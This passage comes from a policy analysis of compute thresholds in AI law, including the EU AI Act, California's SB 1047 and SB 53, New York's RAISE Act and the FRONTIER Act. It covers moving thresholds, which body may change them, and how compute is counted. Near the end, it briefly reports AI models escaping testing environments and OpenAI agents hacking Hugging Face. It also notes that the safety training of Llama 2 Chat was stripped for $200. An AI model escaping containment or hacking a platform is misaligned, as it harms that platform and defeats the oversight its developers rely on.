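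American regulators came closest to a moving threshold in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule issued in January 2025 and since rescinded. The rule required a license to export the weights (the learned parameters) of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and closed models less powerful than the strongest open-weight model. In effect, the threshold was 10^26 operations or the level of the strongest open-weight model, whichever was higher.

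Law firms' summaries of the rule differ on how to compare a closed model with an open one. According to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025), a closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than that of the most advanced published model. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) describes the exempt models as "less powerful" than the best open ones. If a laboratory published an unusually efficient model, a comparison of capability might exempt many closed models that had used more compute, while a comparison of operations would exempt none of them. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask the Commerce Department to do it.

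The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also set relative limits for models built on existing ones. A model derived from an open one was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The rule also let approved foreign data centers fine-tune a controlled model if they used no more than 25% of its original training operations.

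*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that these exemptions made the control on weights largely symbolic. But the link to open models has a sound basis. As with the Power Mac G4, restricting a product does little good when foreign buyers can freely get an equal or better one. The moving part of the threshold also had no effect at first, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model on Epoch AI's list with weights then available, took only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Foreign laboratories could also have moved the American threshold by publishing their weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that limited access to chips makes releasing open weights more attractive to Chinese developers.

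### Secret runs and outliers

A regulator can apply a frontier-relative threshold only if it knows the size of the largest run, which developers increasingly don't disclose. Epoch AI could give no compute figure for 8 of the 33 models it examined. It inferred compute for some others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Any error in the estimate for the largest run shifts the threshold by the same factor.

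The public record also seems to have stalled. Epoch AI's summary, which links to a survey from July 2026, still lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run. If the record had grown fivefold a year from Grok-3 in February 2025, it would have reached about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, nine times Grok 4's figure. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly than the trend or companies have stopped revealing them. If companies have stopped revealing them, a one-tenth rule based on public estimates would set the threshold far too low and cover many models well behind the frontier.

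A regulator could solve part of this problem by requiring developers to report their training compute in confidence. But if it then published a threshold set at exactly one-tenth of the largest run, anyone could calculate the size of that run. To avoid this, the regulator could round the threshold or base it on several runs. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading laboratories might time their disclosures to influence the threshold. A company that announces a very large run raises the threshold for everyone, including for its own smaller models. Concealing the run would instead keep its competitors under the rules for longer.

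Even with perfect information, a single developer can move the threshold for everyone, as xAI would have done with Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, the previous record on its list. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would have risen from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released later that month, took an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the higher threshold would have exempted it from a rule meant for frontier models.

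Basing the threshold on several models makes it much less sensitive to any one of them. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gave a compute figure, the tenth largest took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Without Grok-3, the tenth largest would be 3.4 × 10^25, so adding Grok-3 raises a threshold set at the tenth-largest run by about 6%. It triples a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run, because the next-largest run is Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues similarly suggest using the overall growth trend of frontier models instead of the latest record.

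They also object that a moving threshold makes planning harder for developers, but this concern seems less serious. The size of the largest run to date can never fall, so the threshold can only rise. A company that prepares to be covered might find that it no longer is, but a company that plans to stay below the threshold won't find that the threshold has dropped to cover it. A regulator that corrected an overestimate would lower the threshold, so it should apply corrections only to future models. Kumar and Manning describe a version that would make planning easier still, in which the regulator fixes the threshold at the start of each quarter. Legislators would also need to say whether a model covered at release stays covered after the threshold has passed it. If it does, the number of models under supervision still grows by about 15 a year.

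### Dangers that don't move with the frontier

The hardest objection to a relative threshold is that it can stop covering models that are still dangerous. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help an amateur make a biological weapon. That danger is just as great after another developer trains a model a hundred times larger. With the largest run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and growing fivefold a year, a one-tenth threshold would pass 10^26 in about five months and reach 6 × 10^27 in three years. A new developer could then build the same dangerous model without having to notify the regulator. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from absolute compute or from a model's distance behind the frontier.

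Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but one set relative to the largest training run would rise fivefold a year at the current pace. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress makes a given amount of compute 1.8 to 5.3 times as effective each year. Combined with the fivefold rise, this means the most capable model below the threshold would improve each year as if it had been trained with 9 to 26 times as much compute.

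One reply from supporters of relative thresholds is that society adapts. Erben and colleagues argue that by the time many developers can build a given model, stronger models may help defend against it. They say regulators should try other tools first and lower a compute threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold could cover large numbers of older models. The claim about defense is plausible for some cyberattacks, since defenders can use the stronger models to find and fix weaknesses. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where defense may depend on vaccines and hospitals that take years to prepare.

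The other reply is that frontier rules are aimed at the unknown. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares them to the US Toxic Substances Control Act, under which a manufacturer needs permission to make a chemical that isn't on the government's list of existing substances. On this view, a model more advanced than any before it deserves scrutiny because nobody knows what it can do, and it can leave the frontier category once regulators understand it. The argument supports a moving threshold, but not quite the one in the formula. Regulators learn nothing about a model when a competitor trains a larger one, yet the smaller model might then leave the category before anyone has tested it. Testing may also show that a familiar model is dangerous.

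### When compute stops tracking capability

A moving threshold still measures compute, so it misses models that are more capable than their compute suggests. Cohere, an AI developer with a stake in the rules, noted in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that the 180-billion-parameter Falcon model performed worse than a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The paper recommended dynamic thresholds in place of static ones, among other measures, but a threshold based on the largest run would still have ranked the weaker Falcon model above the Llama model.

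Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems before answering, has further weakened the link between training compute and ability. In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, though the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the original compute. Letting the model think longer when it answers also contributed to the increase. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model, weakens the link in a similar way. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A distilled model could therefore come close to the frontier in ability while using far less than a tenth of the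 compute. The counting rules would have to specify whether to include the teacher's compute, but Epoch AI warns in the same article that changing the threshold's number probably won't be enough.

The same article still describes compute as useful for deciding which models to examine, partly because the most advanced capabilities will probably keep appearing first in the largest training runs.

Defining frontier models by capability avoids using compute as a proxy. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 did this in part. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match what a 10^26-operation model could do in 2024. Developers therefore could not have escaped coverage by using more efficient algorithms. But capabilities are hard to measure reliably, and test results come too late for duties that begin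 before training.

This kind of capability test also works against keeping the rules confined to frontier development. It fixes the standard at 2024 performance, which gets cheaper to reach every year, so it would gradually have covered smaller and smaller developers. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, California legislators replaced the test with the $100 million cost floor. This protected small developers from being covered, but it gave up the bill's protection against small but dangerous models.

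The EU's capability standard moves with the most advanced models, and the Commission can also designate an individual model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A frontier-relative threshold could be combined with a similar power. Most small developers would then stay outside the rules automatically as the frontier advanced, and a regulator that wanted to cover one of their models would have to give reasons for that model.

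## Who may change a threshold, and in which direction

Legislators can keep the authority to change a compute threshold, give it to an agency, ask the agency only for advice, or let the agency move the threshold in only one direction. An agency may need the power to lower a threshold in order to regulate a dangerous model that falls below it, but the same power would let it bring small developers under the law without a legislative vote.

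### Four designs

| Design | Example | Who can raise the figure | Who can lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature only | $100 million cost floor in California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Legislature | Legislature |
| Agency, either way | EU AI Act, Article 51(3); compute figure in SB 1047 | Agency or legislature | Agency or legislature |
| Agency recommends | California SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly advice | Legislature, after yearly advice |
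| Agency, upward only | FRONTIER Act, section 3(f) | Agency or Congress | Congress |

SB 1047 combined two of these designs, since a model had to meet both a compute test and a cost test. Only the legislature could change the cost floor, apart from a yearly inflation adjustment that would have started in 2026 under the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The compute figure would have stayed at 10^26 until 2027, when the state's Government Operations Agency was to start setting it by regulation. A late version of the bill from the California Legislature required the agency to issue new regulations every year and a board to approve them. If the agency missed the 2027 date, 10^26 would have remained in force.

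The agency could have raised or lowered the compute threshold, but lowering it would not have brought in runs below the law's $100 million cost floor. If cloud prices have fallen in line with chip performance per dollar, a 10^26 run that cost $520 million in early 2024 now costs about $160 million. A run of 6 × 10^25 costs just under $100 million, so runs of that size or smaller would have stayed outside the law at any compute threshold.

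The EU gives its executive more discretion. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated, and the Commission may raise or lower it. Under Article 97, the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block an amendment within three months. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make amendments. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold, but it is still 10^25 more than two years after the act became law.

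An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. By September 2025, legislators had removed that power "to address opposition concerns", according to a later Assembly analysis. They had also excluded all models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

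In place of the Attorney General's power, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on "whether and how to update" the definitions (law quoted in Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). The department may recommend a change in either direction, and commentators connect its duty with opposite problems. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), treats it as a way to keep the law from covering more and more developers, since more could cross 10^26 as computing improves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, connects it with the danger that efficiency gains will put riskier models below 10^26. It cites DeepSeek's latest models, which fall below the threshold although US government testing found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

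The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the compute threshold without a new law, but not lower it. Section 3(f) of the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives this power to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision with reasons. The review must consider gains in algorithms and hardware, the cost of training, inflation and the effect on regulated companies. An increase must also go through the usual federal rulemaking process, in which the agency publishes a proposal and takes public comments. It takes effect at least 180 days after the final version is published and applies only to obligations that arise from then on.

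Publishing the reasons would avoid one problem with the $10,000 cash report, which is that nobody at the Treasury can now explain the figure. The 180-day delay is harder to justify, because a waiting period normally gives newly regulated companies time to prepare, and an increase brings no new company under the rules. The delay would mostly keep companies under duties that officials had already decided they shouldn't have, as happened with Apple's Power Mac G4. If reviews came every two years and each increase took another 180 days, the price of a 10^26 run would fall by more than 60% in the meantime at the current pace. The Under Secretary could avoid much of this by reviewing more often.

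### Statute or regulation

In the United States, drafters can put these definitions in a statute, which is more durable, or in an agency rule, which is faster to change. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that legislation can be blocked at more points, while agencies can update a rule more easily and often know the subject better. But a statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is open to fewer legal challenges. An agency can interpret a statutory definition but generally can't override it.

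President Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. The order's own threshold of 10^26 operations applied only until the department did so, and the department could choose measures other than compute. But the scheme depended on a presidential order, which the next president revoked.

Two recent changes in American law make flexible definitions riskier. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the 1984 decision under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means. Under the major questions doctrine, which the court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance.

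Suppose Congress told the Commerce Department to regulate "the most advanced models" and the department set the threshold at 10^23. Developers could argue that such models aren't among the most advanced, and courts would give the department's reading no special deference. If the rule reached thousands of companies, developers could also argue that Congress had never clearly authorized it. An express power to set a number would be much safer from challenge, because *Loper Bright* still requires courts to respect authority that Congress has delegated. Courts therefore offer small developers some protection against an agency that stretches a vague definition, but much less against one that uses a clear power to lower the threshold, so it matters most in that case whether the statute lets the agency move the threshold down as well as up.

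Congress also can't copy the EU's safeguard. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote. Congress can still overturn a regulation with a resolution passed by both houses, but the President can veto the resolution. A power to raise or lower a threshold is therefore harder for Congress to supervise than for EU lawmakers.

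### A dangerous model below the threshold

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Tests then show that the model can help an amateur build a biological weapon. This could happen soon after a larger model gained the same ability. At the rates of algorithmic progress Epoch AI cites, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 6 × 10^25 in four to ten months.

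The model would not be a frontier model under the bill. If its developer had never trained anything above 10^26, it would not have to issue transparency or incident reports. A larger laboratory would have to publish a safety framework, but only for its frontier models. Further training by the same developer would count toward the total, so adding more than 4 × 10^25 would bring the model under the rules.

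The Under Secretary could respond to the model's test results only by declining to raise the threshold. The bill's criteria call for a threshold that covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and they mention algorithmic efficiency, which is mainly a reason to lower the figure. But the same section permits only an increase, and the two-year review covers only whether an increase is warranted.

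The bill also defines catastrophic risk to include only risks from a *frontier developer's frontier model*. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations therefore can't legally pose a catastrophic risk, even if it could help kill thousands of people. The emergency power to suspend a model uses the same definition, so it wouldn't apply either. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would stop posing a catastrophic risk in law on the day the change took effect, although the model hadn't changed. Congress could fix this by defining the risk without reference to compute.

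Congress could also lower the threshold, but only by passing a new law. States might try to act sooner. Their ability to do so would depend on how far the bill's limits on state AI laws extend to models outside its definition of frontier models.

The bill leaves unclear whether the Under Secretary could reverse a mistaken increase. It lets the Under Secretary "increase" the figure specified in the statute, which might mean that the threshold can never come down again. But agencies can usually repeal their own regulations, and repealing the increase would restore the statutory 10^26. On that reading, the Under Secretary could move the threshold up or down, but never below 10^26. Congress should say which it means, because an official who can't undo an increase has good reason to be cautious about making one.

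The EU's rules would already cover the same model, since 6 × 10^25 is six times the threshold. SB 1047's agency could have lowered the compute figure, but the model would still have fallen just short of the cost floor. Under SB 53, the model would stay outside the law until legislators amended it.

### The dispute over 10^25

The starting figure became the subject of a public argument in late 2026. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill set the threshold for large developers at 10^25, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. That is a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act and the state laws.

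David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the proposed 10^25-FLOPs threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the threshold would catch smaller firms and independent developers because it is so far below the frontier, which the article puts at roughly 10^27. Established laboratories could more easily afford to comply, so the rules might help them against their rivals.

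Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 no longer exempts every start-up. By the earlier price calculation, a training run of that size now costs about $16 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay. But his objection is weaker if the threshold applies only to large developers. Whether the rule covers start-ups then depends on how the bill defines "large". A sound definition would protect them better than a higher threshold, because training gets cheaper every year.

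McCandlish replied in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish is an interested party but is in a position to know, and the claim is a strong argument against relying on 10^26 alone. Epoch AI had tentatively put Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, at 1.5 × 10^26, so outsiders might have expected most of its successors to exceed the threshold too. Laws that start at 10^26 may miss most releases from a leading laboratory that their sponsors certainly meant to cover.

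The disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic's most capable models are below the threshold. The company sells models in several sizes, and "most" could refer mainly to the smaller ones. A single model above 10^26 would also make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53. Still, the disclosure weakens the suggestion that 10^25 was a way to burden rivals, since the lower figure would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules.

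Other critics thought the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the Commerce Department could never set standards for safety evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules. A low threshold covers more models, but it does little for safety if the attached duties are weak and officials can't improve them.

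### California's review

McCandlish also cited California's recent review of its definitions. This was probably the report Governor Newsom released on 18 November, which the Government Operations Agency prepared under his September executive order. The Department of Technology's yearly advice is a separate duty that begins in January 2027.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes no new compute threshold. It recommends that California set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also proposes giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Taken literally, standards for all AI companies would apply regardless of the compute threshold. But the announcement also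 refers to oversight for "powerful AI models", so the state may intend a narrower group, which legislators would need to specify in the bill.

The proposals followed a summer in which AI models escaped their testing environments. In one case, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An incident can fall outside a reporting duty for reasons unrelated to compute, so this doesn't show that 10^26 was too high. The case still added to the pressure for a broader law, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

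Legislators would have to vote for an expansion of this kind, so it would not be scope drift. But it shows that restricting agencies does not stop legislators from widening a rule. Although no agency in California can extend SB 53 to small developers, a new law could cover all of them within eighteen months of SB 53's passage.

### For and against a one-way power

Supporters of an upward-only power can cite the Treasury's $10,000 cash-reporting threshold. The Treasury left it unchanged for half a century, but in 2025 its financial crimes unit, FinCEN, needed only an order to cut it to $200 for some businesses near the Mexican border. An AI regulator that wanted more information could likewise lower its threshold to cover small developers, unless it had the power only to raise it. A start-up planning a model below the threshold would then know that only a public vote in Congress could bring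 it under the rules. An upward-only power also lets the regulator correct for the most predictable kind of drift, which cheaper training causes.

One argument against an upward-only power is that officials could raise the threshold as training gets cheaper but could not lower it as algorithms improve. The power could also encourage one-sided lobbying, because companies would have a strong incentive to ask for an increase and nobody could ask the agency for a decrease. Courts might not correct an excessive increase, since a challenger must normally show that a rule has harmed them, and a company freed from a duty has not been harmed.

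Whether the one-way rule is a good idea depends heavily on the starting figure. If Congress starts high, the official cannot lower a threshold that misses dangerous models, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that 10^26 may already be too high to catch them. If Congress starts at 10^25 and covers only large developers, the more likely mistake is covering too many harmless models, which the official can correct by raising the figure. But the official may never do so, just as the Treasury has never raised the cash limit. The lower start still seems better, provided that the definition of a large developer is sound.

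Congress could also keep the one-way rule and deal with unusual models separately. The European Commission can designate a single model below its threshold, and a similar American power would let the Under Secretary act on the 6 × 10^25 model without covering every other model of that size. Congress could guard against overuse by requiring published test results and letting the developer appeal to a court. To lower the threshold for every model, Congress could let the Under Secretary propose a new figure that takes effect only if both houses pass it and the President signs it. *Chadha* doesn't forbid that, because it is ordinary legislation.

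## What counts toward the threshold

Counting more kinds of computation widens a rule without changing its threshold, but legislators may have good reason to do it. If only the main training run counts, developers gain by moving work to stages that don't count, and the counted total becomes a worse guide to what a model can do. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* links this problem to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. The usual fix is an aggregation rule, which adds amounts of computation together before comparing them with the threshold. But a broad aggregation rule can also cover developers who weren't trying to avoid the threshold.

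### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model, according to the copy of the law in AGORA. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it toward answers that score well. The New York State Senate text of the amended RAISE Act has the same clause, and the FRONTIER Act has a nearly identical one.

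Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier model under all three texts, although neither stage reaches 10^26 alone. If only pre-training counted, as Heim and Koessler proposed, the model would fall below the threshold. This choice used to matter little, but by 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, and Epoch AI thought it could soon make up the larger part of training compute.

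The 4 × 10^25 is still open to dispute because reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate the model's attempts and to update its parameters. If three-quarters went to generating attempts and only the updates counted, the total would be 8 × 10^25, under the threshold. The three texts are most naturally read as including both, but the drafters didn't state this explicitly. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. Based on figures in the study by Erben and colleagues, generating each move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it, so a rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

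The total in this example is also only 10% above the threshold, which is within normal measurement error. A developer can estimate training compute from how long its chips ran, or from the size of the model and the amount of data. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so if one gives 1.1 × 10^26, the other could easily give 8 × 10^25. They propose that developers report both and use the geometric mean. Here that is about 9 × 10^25, so the model would not be covered. SB 53's definitions don't specify a method. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

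Another problem with the FRONTIER Act is that it also counts any other "substantial modification", which the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Such changes may require no training. The definition applies only to frontier models, yet the counting rule uses the term to decide whether a model is one. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue criteria for what makes a modification substantial. The Under Secretary may not lower the threshold but would therefore have some say over what counts toward it.

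### Synthetic data and teacher models

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but they contain the most detailed official counting rules. To decide whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, its developer should generally count all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download doesn't count, because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data. Compute for safety tests, failed experiments and training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, doesn't count either.

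Synthetic data usually adds only modestly to the total. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, and Epoch AI describes that model as an extreme case. Merging models can add much more. Under the guidelines, if a developer combines the weights of two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues warn that a merged model's abilities don't grow in proportion to this total, so the rule may cover models that are no more dangerous than the uncovered ones they were made from.

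The biggest counting question is whether a distilled model's total should include the compute used to train its teacher. Suppose a small model takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and its teacher took 3 × 10^26. Counting the teacher's training puts the small model, and every other model that learns from the same teacher, well over the American threshold. Without it, the small model is at a twentieth of the threshold. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, supported a draft of the Commission's guidelines that counted teacher models. The final version doesn't count the compute used to train them.

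New York's original RAISE Act covered a distilled model directly if its teacher was a frontier model and its own compute cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. At the earlier estimate of about $160 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, $5 million now buys roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause could have covered models trained with about one-thirtieth of the main threshold's compute.

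Legislators removed the distillation clause in March 2026, when they adopted California's definition. This did little for start-ups because, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, the original law applied only to developers that had also spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total. The clause would mainly have covered small models from companies that also build very large ones, and those models can now fall outside the law. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that models with identical capabilities may now face different rules, and recommends a definition based on capabilities.

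### Modifying someone else's model

When one company changes a model that another company trained, the Commission treats the second company as the provider of a new model only if it used more than a third as much compute as the original training took. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) of training data. Training the same model on D′ more tokens takes about 6 × P × D′, so the ratio between the two is D′/D. A third of the compute therefore means about a third as much data, whatever the size of the model. The Commission chose a relative limit so that the rule would treat large and small models alike.

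A company that passes the one-third limit by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes. If the original model was one with systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present.

The limit works less well when the original developer keeps its training compute secret. A company that modifies the model and can't find out or estimate that figure must instead use a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original actually took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of that would be 6.7 × 10^25, so the secrecy makes the modifier's limit twenty times lower. Even the lower limit costs roughly $5 million in compute to reach, so a hobbyist or a typical university lab is unlikely to reach it.

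The one-third rule is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that took about 2% of the original compute. Removing the safety training from Llama 2 Chat cost $200. The rule protects small modifiers well, but largely because it excludes changes that take little compute, including dangerous ones.

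California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered fine-tuning only if it met both a $10 million cost floor and a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold is close to the Commission's one-third limit for an original model trained with just over 10^26 operations. The Commission's limit rises for larger originals, while SB 1047's would have stayed the same until a state agency took over setting it in 2027. At today's estimated prices, the cost floor would have exempted fine-tuning runs below about 6 × 10^24 operations, whatever threshold the agency chose.

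Suppose a small firm downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends around $16,000 to fine-tune it with 10^22 FLOP.

| Text | When a firm that modifies a model is covered | This firm | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53; RAISE Act as amended | It used more than 10^26 operations itself | Probably not covered | Whether the original run could count as the firm's own |
| FRONTIER Act | It "trained" a frontier model using more than 10^26 operations | Probably not covered | Whose compute has to exceed the threshold |
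| European Commission guidelines | It used more than a third of the original compute, here 6.7 × 10^25 | Not covered | Little, since even the fallback limit is 3.3 × 10^24 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million | Not covered | Little at this size |
| RAISE Act's removed distillation clause | It distilled a frontier model for over $5 million | Not covered | Little, since the firm made no smaller model |

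Under SB 53 and the New York law, the firm's version may be a frontier model, because the original training run counts toward the model's total. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and the firm has used one ten-thousandth of that. The firm would be a frontier developer only if a court attributed the original developer's compute to it, which seems unlikely. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers, but that list doesn't mention fine-tuning.

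The FRONTIER Act is less clear because it lacks the phrase about compute that the person has used. It covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model using enough computing power, and a regulator could argue that fine-tuning is training and that the model's total compute counts. If that argument succeeded, a firm that fine-tuned the model would have to publish a transparency report before releasing its version and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that says developers count only the compute for training they carried out or paid for.

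### Affiliates and derived models

American texts also add affiliates' money together when deciding which developers carry the heavier duties, so that large companies can't avoid those duties by splitting up. SB 53 and the New York law count affiliates' revenue, while the FRONTIER Act counts both their revenue and their AI spending. A small laboratory controlled by a large group therefore takes on the group's duties. An investor with a minority stake would not normally count as an affiliate, but SB 53 does not define "control".

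The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a company's direct owner, which is probably a drafting mistake. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation as AI spending, so a developer could move into a higher tier partly by testing its models more thoroughly.

The bill is much broader in emergencies. If the Secretary of Commerce suspends a frontier model, the order also covers any model made by modifying its weights, including by fine-tuning or merging, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. It also covers models developed afterward and trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Neither group has a minimum amount of compute. An order could therefore cover a small distilled model that the Secretary could not have suspended on its own, because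 only a frontier model can pose a catastrophic risk under the bill.

This extension exists because suspending a dangerous model achieves little if a near copy stays in use. Its effect on the small firm in the example is uncertain. The firm's version would fall within the order, but the order binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act "in concert or participation" with them. A firm that downloaded the weights a year earlier and has no other contact with the developer would probably not be bound. This is worth clarifying because, according to Rep. Trahan's office, the maximum penalty is $10 million per violation per day and willful violations are crimes.

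### Seven accounting principles

Casper and colleagues propose a more general rule: developers would count all the compute and money they spend on the way to the final system, including on training data and teacher models. The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model it partly learned from.

Two exclusions would narrow the count. First, developers would leave out the compute used to make existing open resources that they obtained for free, because records of how others made them are often poor and anyone can already use them. To stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then excluding it, regulators could still count anything the company had released within, say, the previous six months. Second, developers would leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model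 to refuse criminal requests. They would have to justify this exclusion in a form that auditors could check, since safety work often makes a model more capable too.

The remaining principles concern administration. Regulators would accept reasonable estimates, require an itemized report of each activity, and update thresholds and counting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months. They would also set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and reaching either one would trigger the rules.

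The exclusion for open resources would do the most to protect small developers. The firm in the example would count only its own 10^22 FLOP. Casper and colleagues add that regulators may want a special rule for open models already above the threshold, but they don't propose one. Separate triggers make it harder to confine the rules to frontier development, because they lack the protection that SB 1047's combined tests gave to cheap models. A company that spent heavily on human experts for training data could come under the rules despite using modest compute. The paper argues well that narrow counting leaves gaps, but it doesn't estimate how many more developers its own method would cover.

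Itemized reports would also burden companies near the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count compute by default but exempt developers from detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. This seems a sensible compromise, because averaging the two estimates still leaves a measurement error of about 20%. California's yearly review could also encourage simple rules, because the Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated that judgment is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

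### The ban on splitting cash deposits

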